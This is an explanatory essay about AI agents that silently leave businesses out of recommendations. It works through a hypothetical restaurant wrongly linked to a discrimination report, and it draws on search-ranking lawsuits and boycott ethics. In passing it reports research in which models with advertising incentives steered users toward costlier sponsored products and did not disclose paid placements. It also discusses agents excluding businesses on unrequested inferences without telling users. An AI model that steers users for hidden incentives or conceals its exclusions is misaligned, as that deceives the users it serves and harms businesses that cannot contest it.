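# When AI Agents Steer Customers Away and the Business Never Learns

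## How AI agents leave businesses out, and why the owner sees nothing

An AI agent is an AI system that searches, recommends or buys on a user's behalf. This includes chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity when someone asks them where to eat or which shoes to buy, and programs that also place the order. The operator is the company that runs an agent and sets its default rules.

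AI agents have to leave out almost every business. A city may have thousands of restaurants, but an answer has room for only a handful. The reasons are mostly ordinary, such as the place having no website or the agent never having come across its name. But an agent may also leave out a business because it judges that the business has done something wrong, such as discriminating against customers. The conversation is private, so the owner notices at most a fall in trade, which could have many other causes.

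People disagree about who should be told when an AI agent rejects a business. Some think the agent answers only to its user. Others think the operator owes an accused business notice and a chance to reply, or that independent auditors should test agents in bulk. Much of this disagreement depends on facts about how an agent chooses which businesses to name and what record a rejection leaves.

The growth of AI-assisted shopping is easier to document than its size. Adobe, whose software counts visits to US retail sites, recorded 91% more visits from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). Shopify, which hosts online shops, counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025, according to the German trade-press report *KI-Shopping* (etailment, 2026).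 Before the sales began, the software company Salesforce forecast that AI tools, including agents, would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide online sales from 24 to 30 November, according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). That is about a fifth of sales, but it is a forecast, and "influence" is a vague term.

None of this shows what share of trade passes through agents. Adobe counts clicks on links from AI services to shops, but Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe doesn't publish what share of visits or revenue those clicks make up. Adobe also sells a product for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers. It found that AI-referred visitors are more likely to buy than others, but the analytics firm Quantum Metric found that in the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of AI-referred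 visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits.

According to etailment, automated shopping agents still trigger far fewer orders than human buyers do. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready merchants' websites are for such agents, notes that one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers back to the merchant's own site to complete the purchase. For now, then, agents affect businesses mostly through advice. Counts of clicks to retail sites miss much of that advice, for example when someone reads a chatbot's answer and then books a restaurant table by telephone.

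### One request, step by step

When a user types "find us a restaurant for Saturday", the agent first has to turn the request into something it can search for. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more narrower queries before sending them to outside search providers. A request for good restaurants nearby can become "top restaurants San Francisco", with the city guessed from the user's internet address. If ChatGPT has stored that the user is vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". That query excludes a steakhouse before the search starts, without anyone having judged it.

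The agent next gathers candidates, either from what the model learned in training or through search grounding, which means letting the model consult live web results before it answers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, put the same questions to the same commercial model with search off and with search on, across the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and checked the names against official registries. Only 11% of the doctors it recommended matched a clinician in the right city with search off, compared with 64% with search on. The model did better on restaurants, probably because people write about them so much. Even with search off, 96% of the distinct restaurants it named were on Google Maps.

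In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that Google showed in two districts of Bali, then collected 2,208 answers from four search-grounded assistants. The assistants never recommended most of those venues. Venues with a website had nearly double the odds of being recommended (an odds ratio of 1.92), and listed prices, more reviews and more mentions on the web were also associated with higher odds. Star ratings had no detectable association with whether a venue was recommended, but among recommended venues, those with better ratings were more likely to be named first. This suggests that different factors affect whether a venue appears in an answer and how high it ranks there. These are correlations, and a well-run restaurant may have both a website and other merits that the study could not measure. The study's funder, Norly, sells review-management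 and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and could benefit from the main finding, though Pitenin published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

Commercial agreements also affect which businesses and products an agent considers. Yelp now licenses its reviews, ratings and business details to OpenAI, according to Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026), so the agent can use the same data to find a restaurant and to judge its reputation. For products, OpenAI takes in catalogue data from Shopify and has connected large retailers such as Target and Best Buy. If a restaurant's website blocks OpenAI's search crawler, the site is ineligible for ChatGPT's results. A site that allows the crawler may still not appear, as OpenAI writes that "Placement is not guaranteed."

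Filters then remove some candidates. OpenAI describes its shopping research feature as "avoiding low-quality or spammy sites" and offers an allowlisting process for merchants who want to be sure they are available to it. The user's own history may also act as a filter. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a user who once mentioned disliking clowns and later asks for funny dog costumes. ChatGPT may leave clown costumes out of the results.

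The model then ranks the businesses that remain, and better data does not necessarily prevent neglect at this stage. For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) gave five models a fixed list of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood and asked for ten, repeating the request for 320 fictional users of varying age, income, sex and place of residence. With the list, the models almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants, but on average 41.5% of the listed restaurants never came up for any user. Random picking would have left out practically none after 320 draws, so the models consistently preferred some restaurants.

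It is less clear which businesses lose from this. Dasilva (2026), in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*, describes an analysis of 460,000 AI shopping responses in which large and small retailers each supplied about 38% of the cited sources, but big chains took 52% of the top recommendations and small businesses 20%. Dasilva runs a company that sells software to retailers and helped produce the research. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Agents Are Rewriting Retail Power* predicts roughly the opposite, arguing that software does not tire and has no reason to skip small sellers. When Chen and colleagues simulated how their models' choices would affect restaurant spending, money moved from chains and quick-service outlets to independent and full-service restaurants, which gives that prediction some support. Whether large or small businesses lose may vary by trade.

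The agent then shortens the list. The assistants in Bali typically named between three and eight venues, so users usually never see a restaurant that an agent ranks tenth, though they would still have it on the page if it ranked tenth in search results.

A restaurant can also be left out when the user wants to book a table. ChatGPT can show available tables from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, but it has no booking button for a restaurant that none of them covers. Missing information can also stop a purchase. *Get In, Decide, Prove* recounts a trial in which an agent had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave the nightly rate and mentioned a compulsory charge but left out tax, so the agent could not work out whether the stay was within budget. If the agent had given up and booked elsewhere, the resort would have lost a guest because its page omitted the tax.

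### Omission, low rank, warning and exclusion

In these steps, the agent mostly omits businesses. It may do so for any reason, including having no information about them. A low ranking is milder, as long as the list is long enough to include the business. Neither implies that anyone has a poor opinion of the business.

When an agent warns a customer, it names the business and criticizes it, and such warnings work. In a February 2026 Envision Horizons survey of 1,035 US adults, 50.9% of those who shop with AI had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns, according to EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*. The figure relies on people's recollection and counts all concerns alike, whether about battery life or racism. Still, a warning lets the customer see the accusation and doubt it, check it or mention it to staff.

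An exclusion is a type of omission in which damaging information leads the agent to leave out a business it would otherwise have named. Exclusions are hard to establish because they depend on what the agent would have done without that information. Testing for one requires removing the information, repeating the same request and checking whether the agent then names the business.

In a hypothetical case, a family restaurant called Marino's has good reviews. Years ago, a newspaper in another city reported that an unrelated restaurant there, also called Marino's, had turned customers away because of their race. When the agent looks for somewhere to eat on Saturday, it finds the family restaurant's reviews and the old report, treats them as being about the same business, and recommends three other places. This error is a false positive, meaning that the agent has treated an innocent business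 as a wrongdoer.

A model could plausibly be placing real doctors in the wrong city. Ibrahim and Zaki checked doctors' names that a commercial model had produced from memory. Of the names that matched nobody in the right city, 46% belonged to a real clinician somewhere else. Some of those matches will be coincidences, since in a country the size of the United States almost any common first name and surname belong to some doctor. But a user given such a name can't easily notice the error, and neither can the doctor.

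Marino's also suffers a silent exclusion, meaning the business gets no sign of it that the family could tell apart from ordinary changes in demand. By contrast, when a business is caught up in a news story, Yelp puts a Media Attention Alert on its page, where both customers and the owner can read it. Yelp reported 58% more of these alerts in 2025 than the year before. If Yelp put an alert on the wrong Marino's, the family would probably call Yelp the same day, but they don't see the agent's answer, so they have no reason to call anyone.

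### Where an exclusion can come from

The most straightforward source is the user, who may tell the agent to avoid any restaurant with a record of discrimination. Many people shop by their principles, and a University at Buffalo (2026) commentary on shopping agents gives the example of deliberately buying fair-trade goods. Agents can be very responsive to such wishes. In the analysis Dasilva describes, adding the word "independent" to a shopping request more than doubled the share of small and local retailers among the recommendations. A user who gives such an instruction knows that the agent is filtering restaurants, but not which ones it has removed or whether it identified the right Marino's.

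An agent may also infer the user's values. Someone who has talked to it at length about civil rights might get a list that omits Marino's without having asked for that. OpenAI accepts that such inferences can be wrong, since the user who dislikes clowns may have been open to a clown costume. There is evidence that models infer more than people tell them. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same generous budget stated for every user, the models still sent the richest profiles to restaurants costing $13.30 more per transaction than those they chose for the poorest. The models inferred taste and spending from income, age, sex and residence. The experiment did not test whether models also infer moral convictions and drop businesses accordingly.

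The third possibility is a rule or a list of flagged businesses that the operator maintains. OpenAI lists several influences on its product results: the user's request and stored context, data from merchants and other third parties, the model's output before it looks at new search results, and the company's own safety standards and product policies. It mentions no rule about firms accused of discrimination, and no other operator's deployed agent is publicly known to have one. There is therefore no public evidence that agents today blacklist alleged discriminators. This is only weak evidence that none do, because operators describe their selection methods only in outline and may keep such a list unpublished.

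The remaining possibility is that the model avoids the business without being instructed to. The old newspaper report might have been in its training data or might turn up in its search results, and the model might avoid the name as a cautious person would. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's answers before any search can affect the selection, so the training data could play a part. The closest thing to a measurement is an incidental finding in Ibrahim and Zaki's work on financial advisers. The model named fewer firms with misconduct records when search was on, although the questions had not asked it to avoid them. Part of that change came from a shift towards small local firms, which have cleaner records anyway.

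Researchers have documented omission and bias thoroughly, in several trades and with large samples. Exclusion over an accusation of discrimination is still an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because the audits by Ibrahim and Zaki, by Pitenin and by Chen and colleagues observed which real businesses came up but didn't test whether adding or removing an accusation changed the results. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced ACES, a simulated shop in which researchers can test how buying agents react to price, ratings, reviews, product text and position on the page. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of an accusation against the seller.

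How an exclusion can be corrected depends on its source. If an operator put Marino's on an exclusion list, the operator can remove it. If a user's instruction excluded the wrong restaurant, the user can withdraw it, provided they learn of the mistake. If the agent tends to leave Marino's out unprompted, there may be no entry to delete, only an association that affects some conversations.

### The comparison with shadow-banning

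Online forums have long had a similar practice called shadow-banning, which means blocking a user or hiding their posts from others without the user noticing. The user's comments still appear on their own screen. Moderators adopted the method against spammers and troublemakers, hoping that people who got no reaction would lose interest and leave. More recently, the term has also come to include subtler measures, such as ranking posts lower. Some users are shadow-banned by mistake, and because the ban is secret, they can't complain until they find out some other way.

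Shadow-banned users sometimes discover the ban. It attaches to their account, so they can log out, or borrow a friend's phone, and look for the missing post. They also have one company to write to. Reddit once accidentally shadow-banned a user for a year, and it restored the comments after the user contacted support.

The family at Marino's may have none of these things. An agent can recommend a restaurant or pass it over even if the restaurant has no account with the agent's operator. The owner has no public post to check, because the exclusion happened in a stranger's conversation and may have depended on what that stranger said a month earlier. The owner could ask the agent the same question and get a list with Marino's at the top. A banned user knows which forum to suspect, but a restaurant owner who has a quiet Saturday may blame the weather, the roadworks or the new place across the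 street without ever thinking of AI agents.

Online merchants are somewhat better placed. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* directs them to Shopify for guidance on product data and order attribution, which traces a sale to the channel it came from. A merchant can therefore see orders arrive through an agent and notice when they stop. But attribution records only completed sales, so it doesn't show when an agent left the shop out. Restaurants that take bookings through OpenTable or Resy have an account with the booking service, but not with the company whose agent made the choice. OpenAI invites people to contact its support staff when a restaurant result in ChatGPT is not working, but the owner of Marino's would need to know that a result had gone wrong, and only the customer who went elsewhere saw it.

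## The view that the agent answers only to its user

On one view, an agent that leaves out Marino's owes an explanation only to the customer. The argument is that customers may refuse to buy from a business without giving a reason, and may let someone else decide for them, as they do when they ask a friend to choose the restaurant. Handing over the choice doesn't give Marino's a claim on their custom that it didn't have before. So, on this view, nobody owes the family a message when an AI agent leaves out Marino's on a customer's behalf.

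The argument applies even when the customer is wrong. If someone walks past Marino's because they have confused it with the restaurant in the newspaper, few people would say they must go in and tell the owner. If customers may act on their own mistakes, they may presumably act on a friend's too. False positives alone therefore don't refute the view, and critics have to show that an AI agent differs from the friend in some way that matters.

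### Boycotts as market choice

In *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, Mills and Saprai (2018) describe what they call the orthodox view of consumer boycotts. On this view, people in a market economy are free to make a deal (freedom of contract) and free to decline one (freedom from contract). If shoppers may turn down a product because of its price or looks, they may also boycott it because they object to how the firm behaves.

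The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argued that boycotts are legitimate whatever their motive, because they are voluntary. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* republished by the Mises Institute, he grants that a boycott may drive away a firm's customers and serve a reprehensible cause. His remedy for a bad boycott is a counter-boycott, but the family at Marino's could hardly organize one against a refusal they had never heard of. Rothbard also defended the blacklists of union organizers that employers used to circulate. Anyone who thinks those blacklists were wrong has to explain where the freedom to refuse stops, and the same question would arise if an operator kept a similar list of businesses.

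Mills and Saprai think the orthodox view fails once a buyer has signed a contract, so they look for a deeper justification. They argue that a boycott can be justified even if it is unlikely to change the firm's conduct, since a single shopper can neither control other shoppers nor predict how the firm will respond. One of their examples is the journalist Steve Bloomfield, who boycotted his football club, Aston Villa, because it had signed a player known to have used racist language, though he did not expect to make a difference. They justify his boycott by appeal to moral integrity, which means living up to commitments that a person genuinely and reasonably holds.

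A customer who tells an agent to avoid discriminators can use this defence even if no restaurant notices. But the defence depends on that customer's commitments. Mills and Saprai also define a boycott as intentionally not dealing with a firm because one objects to its practices. Customers who don't know that their agent dropped Marino's have no such intention, so they are not boycotting it.

In *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice*, Radzik (2017) considers whether boycotters are avoiding complicity, protesting, punishing or coercing. A silent exclusion best fits avoiding complicity, and it can hardly be a protest because the business never hears it. *Dissidents and Innocents* (2018) argues that boycotts in their minimal form need little justification, since they exercise basic freedoms such as speech and association. Waheed Hussain would hold shoppers who try to change firms' behaviour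 to stricter rules than bargain-hunters. Fink and Schubert call this position incoherent in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*.

### Privacy and protected opinion

The customer's privacy is another reason not to tell the business. In a small town, a message that someone wanted a table for six on Saturday and rejected Marino's over racism could identify a particular family and reveal their convictions to a business they had chosen to avoid. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for agents that run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and that can block attempts to track the user online. Reporting each refusal to the business would work against that aim. But some notices might not expose the customer, and privacy is not a reason to withhold those.

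US courts have given this view a legal argument by treating search rankings as the search company's opinion. The first case involved Search King, which placed advertisements on websites that ranked highly on Google. PageRank is Google's score for how significant a page is. Google lowered the PageRank of Search King's own sites and claimed that the company's business undermined the integrity of the system. Search King lost traffic and sued.

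In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the scores. Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* explains that the court held a PageRank to be an opinion, protected by the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech unless it is provably false. Google had admitted lowering the scores deliberately, but the court found that Google "owes no duty to rank, or refrain from ranking, Search King". The court dismissed the case in May 2003, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

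Search King's owner complained that his company was "accused, judged and executed without so much as a notice of intent". Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Suit Against Google* (2003) quotes him with little sympathy, arguing that Google had simply found his sites irrelevant. But Google had objected to what the company did, so the case resembles an exclusion more than an ordinary low ranking.

Later plaintiffs also lost. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012), a paper commissioned by Google, cites a 2007 ruling that refused to make Google and Microsoft list a site prominently. The paper compares search engines to guidebooks, which also choose the restaurants and shops they mention. The website KinderStart's antitrust claims failed too. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (2007) found that removing the site from Google's results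 and lowering its PageRank were not enough to show predatory conduct.

Furman (2014), a federal judge in New York, examined the constitutional question at length in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*. Democracy activists had accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of blocking their writings from its US results. Furman dismissed their suit, relying partly on a Supreme Court decision that struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right of reply in newspapers that criticized them. A law requiring operators to publish an accused restaurant's reply could face the same constitutional objection.

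But Furman was ruling on political speech, and he left open whether search engines could be liable for false statements about their results. He also noted that the law gives less protection to speech that merely proposes a commercial transaction. An agent that recommends a restaurant and offers to book a table is closer to that kind of speech than Baidu's results were.

A dispute between Google and the company e-ventures raised a question that matters more to Marino's. Google had removed the company's sites from its results for breaking its rules. In 2016 the court let the claims proceed, reasoning that it was possible to prove whether e-ventures had broken those rules. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right* (2016) called this the court's best point, but still a weak one. Google won in February 2017 (Goldman, *First Amendment Protects Google's De-Indexing of "Pure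 Spam" Websites*). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017), the court held that removing the sites was not a false statement, and noted that Google had announced neither the removal nor its reasons.

Whether a restaurant turned customers away because of their race is also a question of fact. An agent makes a false statement if it wrongly tells a customer that Marino's did so, but not if it just leaves Marino's out. If courts applied the 2017 reasoning to AI agents, operators might face less legal risk when their agents exclude businesses silently than when they explain why.

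The opinion cases are also hard to reconcile with the delegation argument, because they protect rankings as the search company's own speech. If leaving out Marino's expresses the operator's opinion, the customer's freedom not to buy can't justify it. A legal right to say nothing also doesn't settle what an operator ought to do, since a newspaper may be free to refuse to print a reply and still treat someone badly by refusing.

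### What the agent owes its user

Under this view, the agent has demanding duties to its user and none to the business. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who works between two sides. They describe today's digital platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves, and expect platform companies' agents to do the same. They propose "agent advocates" that act only for the user, who could see and control what the agent does. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards that let agents work across services, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

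Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, want AI agents to have the same fiduciary duties as human agents, which are legal duties to put the client's interests first. An agent booking a flight would have to find the cheapest one that suits the traveller, even if another airline paid the operator a commission. They cite research from the University of Washington and Princeton in which models given advertising incentives mostly steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at twice the price of an identical alternative, and failed to disclose paid placements. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* also calls for a "duty of loyalty" and for agents whose actions are "expected and explainable".

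These proposals mainly target operators that profit at the user's expense. Marino's has a different problem, since an agent could drop it while sincerely trying to serve the user. Neither Owens and Law nor Consumer Reports asks agents to tell users which businesses they left out. But the delegation argument seems to require them to, because users can't correct or withdraw a refusal they don't know their agent made.

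The agent could not list every restaurant it left out, but it could list the ones it ruled out for a specific reason. Below its three recommendations, it could say that it excluded Marino's because of a report of racial discrimination, link to the report and offer to put the restaurant back. A customer who opened the link might notice that the report was about another city. This assumes that the agent can identify its own reasons, but a model's stated reasons may not match what drove its choice.

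### How well the argument fits each source of exclusion

The argument is strongest when a user has told the agent to avoid businesses that discriminate. The user has made the decision, and the agent only carries it out. If the agent confuses two restaurants called Marino's and rules out the innocent one, it fails the user as well as the restaurant. On this view, though, only the user has grounds to complain.

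The view is weaker when the agent infers the user's values. Mills and Saprai give the example of a vegetarian whose beliefs about animal cruelty are also a reason to avoid cosmetics firms that test on animals. An agent could reasonably draw that connection. But they observe that people who boycott rarely avoid every firm that does wrong, and tend to pick the wrongs that trouble them most. Someone who often discusses civil rights may still not want an agent to rule out a restaurant because of an old newspaper report. The agent could ask before acting on such a guess, and if the user said yes, it would be following an instruction.

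When the model avoids a business without being told to, it is unclear whose decision the argument defends. CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) raised a similar doubt about PageRank, pointing out that an automatic ranking need not reflect any person's judgment. Furman answered that people write the algorithms and build their judgments into them. That answer fits a formula for counting links better than it fits a language model, whose engineers may never have considered how it should treat an old accusation against a restaurant. A defender could still say that anyone who asks for a good restaurant is asking the agent to use its judgment, including caution about bad reports.

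The argument is weakest for a rule that an operator applies by default to millions of users who never chose it. Such a rule doesn't express their consciences, and most of them might reject it if asked. The operator also has far more influence than any one shopper. Mills and Saprai mention the worry that many individual refusals could add up to a disproportionate punishment, and a default rule would coordinate those refusals without anyone having to agree to them, much as a campaign organizer does with supporters' refusals. Even a defender of consumer boycotts asks campaigners to be proportionate and transparent, according to Civilresistance.info's summary of a 2018 article.

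A defender could reply that users chose the agent and can leave, much as Furman wrote that a dissatisfied Baidu user could reach Google with one click. But users have no reason to leave an agent over a rule they don't know about. Kapoor and colleagues also expect switching to become harder as agents learn more about their users over the years. Telling users about the rule and letting them turn it off would help, though many people never change a default.

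### Whether telling the user is enough

Even a user who receives a full explanation has little reason to investigate. Checking the report takes time, the agent has already suggested three other restaurants, and most of the benefit of finding a mistake would go to Marino's. Many users would probably read the explanation and eat somewhere else, judging by the survey on warnings that EMARKETER reported.

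Disclosure could also make things worse for the restaurant. If the agent silently excludes Marino's, the restaurant loses a booking. If the agent explains why, the customer may believe that Marino's turns people away because of their race, and may repeat it to friends. But a neighbour who knows the family might see the mistake at once.

No one knows how often users would alert the business. Suppose one in a thousand did, independently of the others. If agents excluded Marino's 50 times in a year, the family would have about a 5% chance of hearing from anyone. With 500 exclusions the chance would be about 39%, but by then the restaurant would probably have lost many customers. A user who puts Marino's back on their own list changes nothing for anyone else unless the operator collects such corrections and acts on them.

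## The view that an accused business is owed notice and a reply

Those who think Marino's should be told argue that an agent uses its users' buying power against a restaurant when it leaves the restaurant out over an accusation. People who use power over others usually have to give reasons and listen to an answer, so on this view the agent's operator should have to do the same.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued for limits on this kind of power in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, calls his theory perhaps the most prominent of its type, though she rejects it. Hussain wrote about shoppers and did not extend his argument to AI agents.

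### Hussain's six conditions

Hussain wrote about people who buy, or refuse to buy, partly to give others an economic incentive to behave differently. A shopper might choose fair-trade coffee so that manufacturers treat growers better. Many people approve of that, but Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the question of whether shoppers may also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to drop books they find offensive.

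Hussain compares buying with voting. Society creates and maintains markets, and markets, like elections, give people power over one another. Citizens may not sell their votes, because the rich could then buy elections and voting would no longer protect everyone's rights. Hussain thought buying power needs limits for a similar reason. If shoppers may use it freely to settle public questions, the rich and the well organized get more say than others, through bargaining instead of persuasion.

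He therefore held that people may use buying power to change others' conduct only under six conditions, which Fink and Schubert quote in full. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The pressure takes away nobody's basic liberties.
2. It significantly advances a goal that rests on a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
4. The people directing the pressure deliberate, and they represent those concerned.
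5. Their deliberation yields standards and arguments on which legislators could later build.
6. The effort as a whole aims to make the issue known and, if need be, to bring it before the legislature.

Hussain exempted shoppers who care only about price and quality, because he thought markets could deliver their large benefits only if people shopped that way. According to Hassoun, Hussain also made an exception for injustices so bad that people need not put democratic politics first.

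None of the conditions explicitly requires a campaign to write to the accused firm. But a campaign can hardly represent everyone concerned if it never hears from the firm, and it can't make an issue known if it tells no one. Excluding a firm silently involves no deliberation and gives legislators no information to act on.

Applied strictly, though, the conditions rule out much more than failing to tell the business. US law already bans racial discrimination in restaurants, so the democratic process has dealt with the issue. Hussain's theory therefore seems to leave little room even for a well-publicized campaign against restaurants that discriminate, unless the law is failing badly. Anyone who uses his theory to argue for notice has to accept that result or explain why the third condition should be dropped.

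### Replies to Hussain

Fink and Schubert object that the conditions depend on the shopper's motive. Suppose a boycotter has violated a supplier's freedom of expression. On Hussain's view, the conditions would no longer apply to her if she stopped caring about anyone else and bought purely on price. Fink and Schubert find it implausible that becoming more selfish could improve her moral standing.

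They also argue that Hussain's position contradicts itself. As they reconstruct it, the conditions apply to any practice that changes society significantly, but not to a practice that is essential to making some people much better off without making anyone worse off. Shopping on price fits both descriptions. Hussain himself wrote that it has an enormous impact on social life and has helped to produce new kinds of work and even new cities. His premises therefore imply that bargain-hunters both are and are not subject to the conditions.

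These objections damage Hussain's distinction between types of shopper, but they don't help an operator much. Fink and Schubert think that if his reasoning supports any conditions, it supports them for purchases that change society, whatever the buyer's motive. A single diner who avoids Marino's has almost no effect on society, but an operator whose agent applied one rule to every restaurant in a country could change how the whole trade behaves. On their reading, the conditions could then apply to the operator whether or not a language model can have a motive.

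Fink and Schubert concede that a successful boycott can work like a buyers' cartel, which hurts sellers and can leave people worse off overall. They give this limited weight because such cartels are stable and effective only under narrow conditions. But a default rule in a popular AI agent could keep such a cartel stable.

They propose that the state should protect people from the effects of economic change, through measures such as unemployment insurance and limited liability, and that consumers should take on the duty only where the state fails. Those measures might reduce the harm if Marino's closed, but they wouldn't correct the mistake that caused it to close.

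MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they openly call market vigilantism. They treat market pressure as one of many ways to try to improve the world, alongside political activism and volunteering. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, count them among writers who give boycotts an important place in democratic politics, at least where the formal process is corrupt, missing or otherwise failing. Pickard and Matsuo (2023) also defend ethical buying against Hussain, though Matsuo calls for restraint.

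This defence is hard to extend to silent exclusions. One of MacDonald and Barry's examples is threatening to withhold purchases in response to a firm's wrongful conduct, and a threat works only if the firm knows about it.

Hassoun takes a middle position. She thinks people may buy as they like within the rules where institutions are just, and may pursue change outside democratic politics where they are not, provided the change is actually for the better. She imagines shoppers who support a forest certification scheme without knowing that it contributes to deforestation, and she denies that their good intentions justify their support. By that standard, good intentions wouldn't justify punishing the wrong Marino's, even in an unjust society.

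### Why a silent sanction fails

In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook and other social media as part of the #StopHateForProfit campaign. Lechterman and colleagues judge the campaign by five conditions adapted from theories of just war. A boycott needs a good cause and a plausible way of succeeding. Its harms must be proportionate. Its organizers should first rule out less coercive methods, and they should publish reasonable demands and make clear what would end the boycott. Lechterman and colleagues write that without clear goals, a boycott becomes "an empty and vindictive exercise of coercion".

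The campaign published its demands, which included a senior civil rights post and regular outside audits for hate and misinformation. It barely reduced Facebook's revenue, but it dominated much of that summer's business news, and Lechterman and colleagues think it may have contributed to later scrutiny by lawmakers. If so, the campaign worked mainly by communicating a message.

If an agent quietly sends diners away from the other Marino's, the one that really did discriminate, the owner won't know why and may respond by cutting prices or changing the menu. The exclusion fails as an attempt to change the restaurant's conduct, even though the accusation is true.

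An operator could reply that publishing its general rule is enough, because restaurants that know agents avoid places with a record of discrimination have a reason to behave well, even if nobody writes to them individually. This might deter some restaurants from discriminating. But a restaurant already excluded would not know that the rule had been applied to it, or how to get back in. Good behaviour would also protect restaurants less if the agent often confused those with similar names.

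Dean (2026), in *Our dollar is our voice*, argues that an ethical boycott "should aim to make itself redundant". As a student in the 1990s, he gave up KitKats for years because a friend told him about a boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of baby formula. He later learned that the organizers had lifted the boycott years before that conversation. While writing his article, he found another group still urging people to avoid Nestlé, and was left unsure what to do. An agent that relies on an old report could repeat the friend's mistake with thousands of users, and a restaurant that had reformed would have no chance to say so.

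Lechterman and colleagues have extra worries about boycotts by companies. Executives can take a political position without consulting employees or shareholders, and outsiders may not be able to tell a sincere reason from a cover for business strategy. For example, an operator that earned commission from one booking service might be quicker to find fault with restaurants that used another. Stating its reasons would let others check them, though it would not prove that the operator was sincere.

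### When avoidance only protects the user

The most natural defence of silence is that the agent isn't punishing anyone. A family that has experienced racist treatment may just want a pleasant evening. An agent that steers them away from a restaurant with a record of turning away families like theirs is doing what a friend would do, and the family is just as safe if the restaurant never hears about it. Hussain's conditions cover only buying that aims to change others' conduct, so they don't apply here. He expressly set aside people who refuse to buy because they don't want to be complicit in wrongdoing, and this family isn't trying to reform anyone either.

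Protecting customers can also justify acting on weak evidence. The family loses little if the agent steers them away because of a false report, since they can eat somewhere else, but staff may humiliate them at the door if the agent ignores a true one.

But this defence covers only users who face the risk, not customers the restaurant would gladly have served. If the agent drops the restaurant for those customers too, it is either punishing the restaurant or keeping them from supporting it, and they may not have asked for either.

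The danger also has to be real. Avoiding the innocent Marino's takes trade from it without protecting anyone, and the same may be true of a restaurant that has changed hands since the report.

Even when the danger is real, the need to protect customers explains why the agent should act before hearing from the restaurant, but not why the restaurant should never be told. The agent can send the family elsewhere on Saturday, and the operator can write to Marino's on Monday. If the restaurant then shows that the report is about somewhere else, the agent can offer later users a better choice.

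### What the accused business knows

Notice also gives the business a chance to correct a mistake, which matters whether the agent is punishing the restaurant or protecting the user. The agent is relying on a newspaper report and a matching name. The family could use their lease, business registration and opening date to prove in a few minutes that the report is about another restaurant. A customer doesn't have this evidence, and the family has no reason to produce it unless the operator tells them what the accusation is.

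Mills and Saprai mention the worry that nothing settles how much evidence boycotters need, or who has to supply it. A public boycott at least allows others to check the accusation. According to Dean, many people left Spotify in late 2025 because its chief executive had invested in a military technology company that they believed was supplying weapons to Israel. The military company had no contracts with Israel. Dean could point out the mistake because the boycotters had stated their reasons, but nobody can do that for a restaurant when an agent accuses it in a private conversation.

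This argument works best for questions of identity and date, because official records can often settle them. It is weaker when the agent has identified the right restaurant but the owner denies what the newspaper reported, for example by saying that the kitchen had already closed when the customers arrived. The owner may know what happened but also has a reason to lie, and the customers have evidence too. The owner's denial should not automatically clear the restaurant, though it may show that the agent treated an allegation as fact.

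### Due process for automated decisions

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued for notice by examining US government computer systems that had taken over decisions from officials. In some of her examples, a system confused people who shared a name. A federal system for locating parents who owed child support matched the wrong man to a $206,000 debt. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office of the mistake. The "No Fly" system, which screens air passengers against a list of suspected terrorists, produced tens of thousands of matches for government review between 2003 and January 2006. More than half were misidentifications.

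Colorado's benefits system sent one family 71 conflicting notices about their health coverage in six months. When it turned people down, the only explanation it gave could be "Eligibility Denied." The Colorado and Texas systems also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision (an audit trail), so staff could not trace errors. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that programmers had introduced wrong rules more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose.

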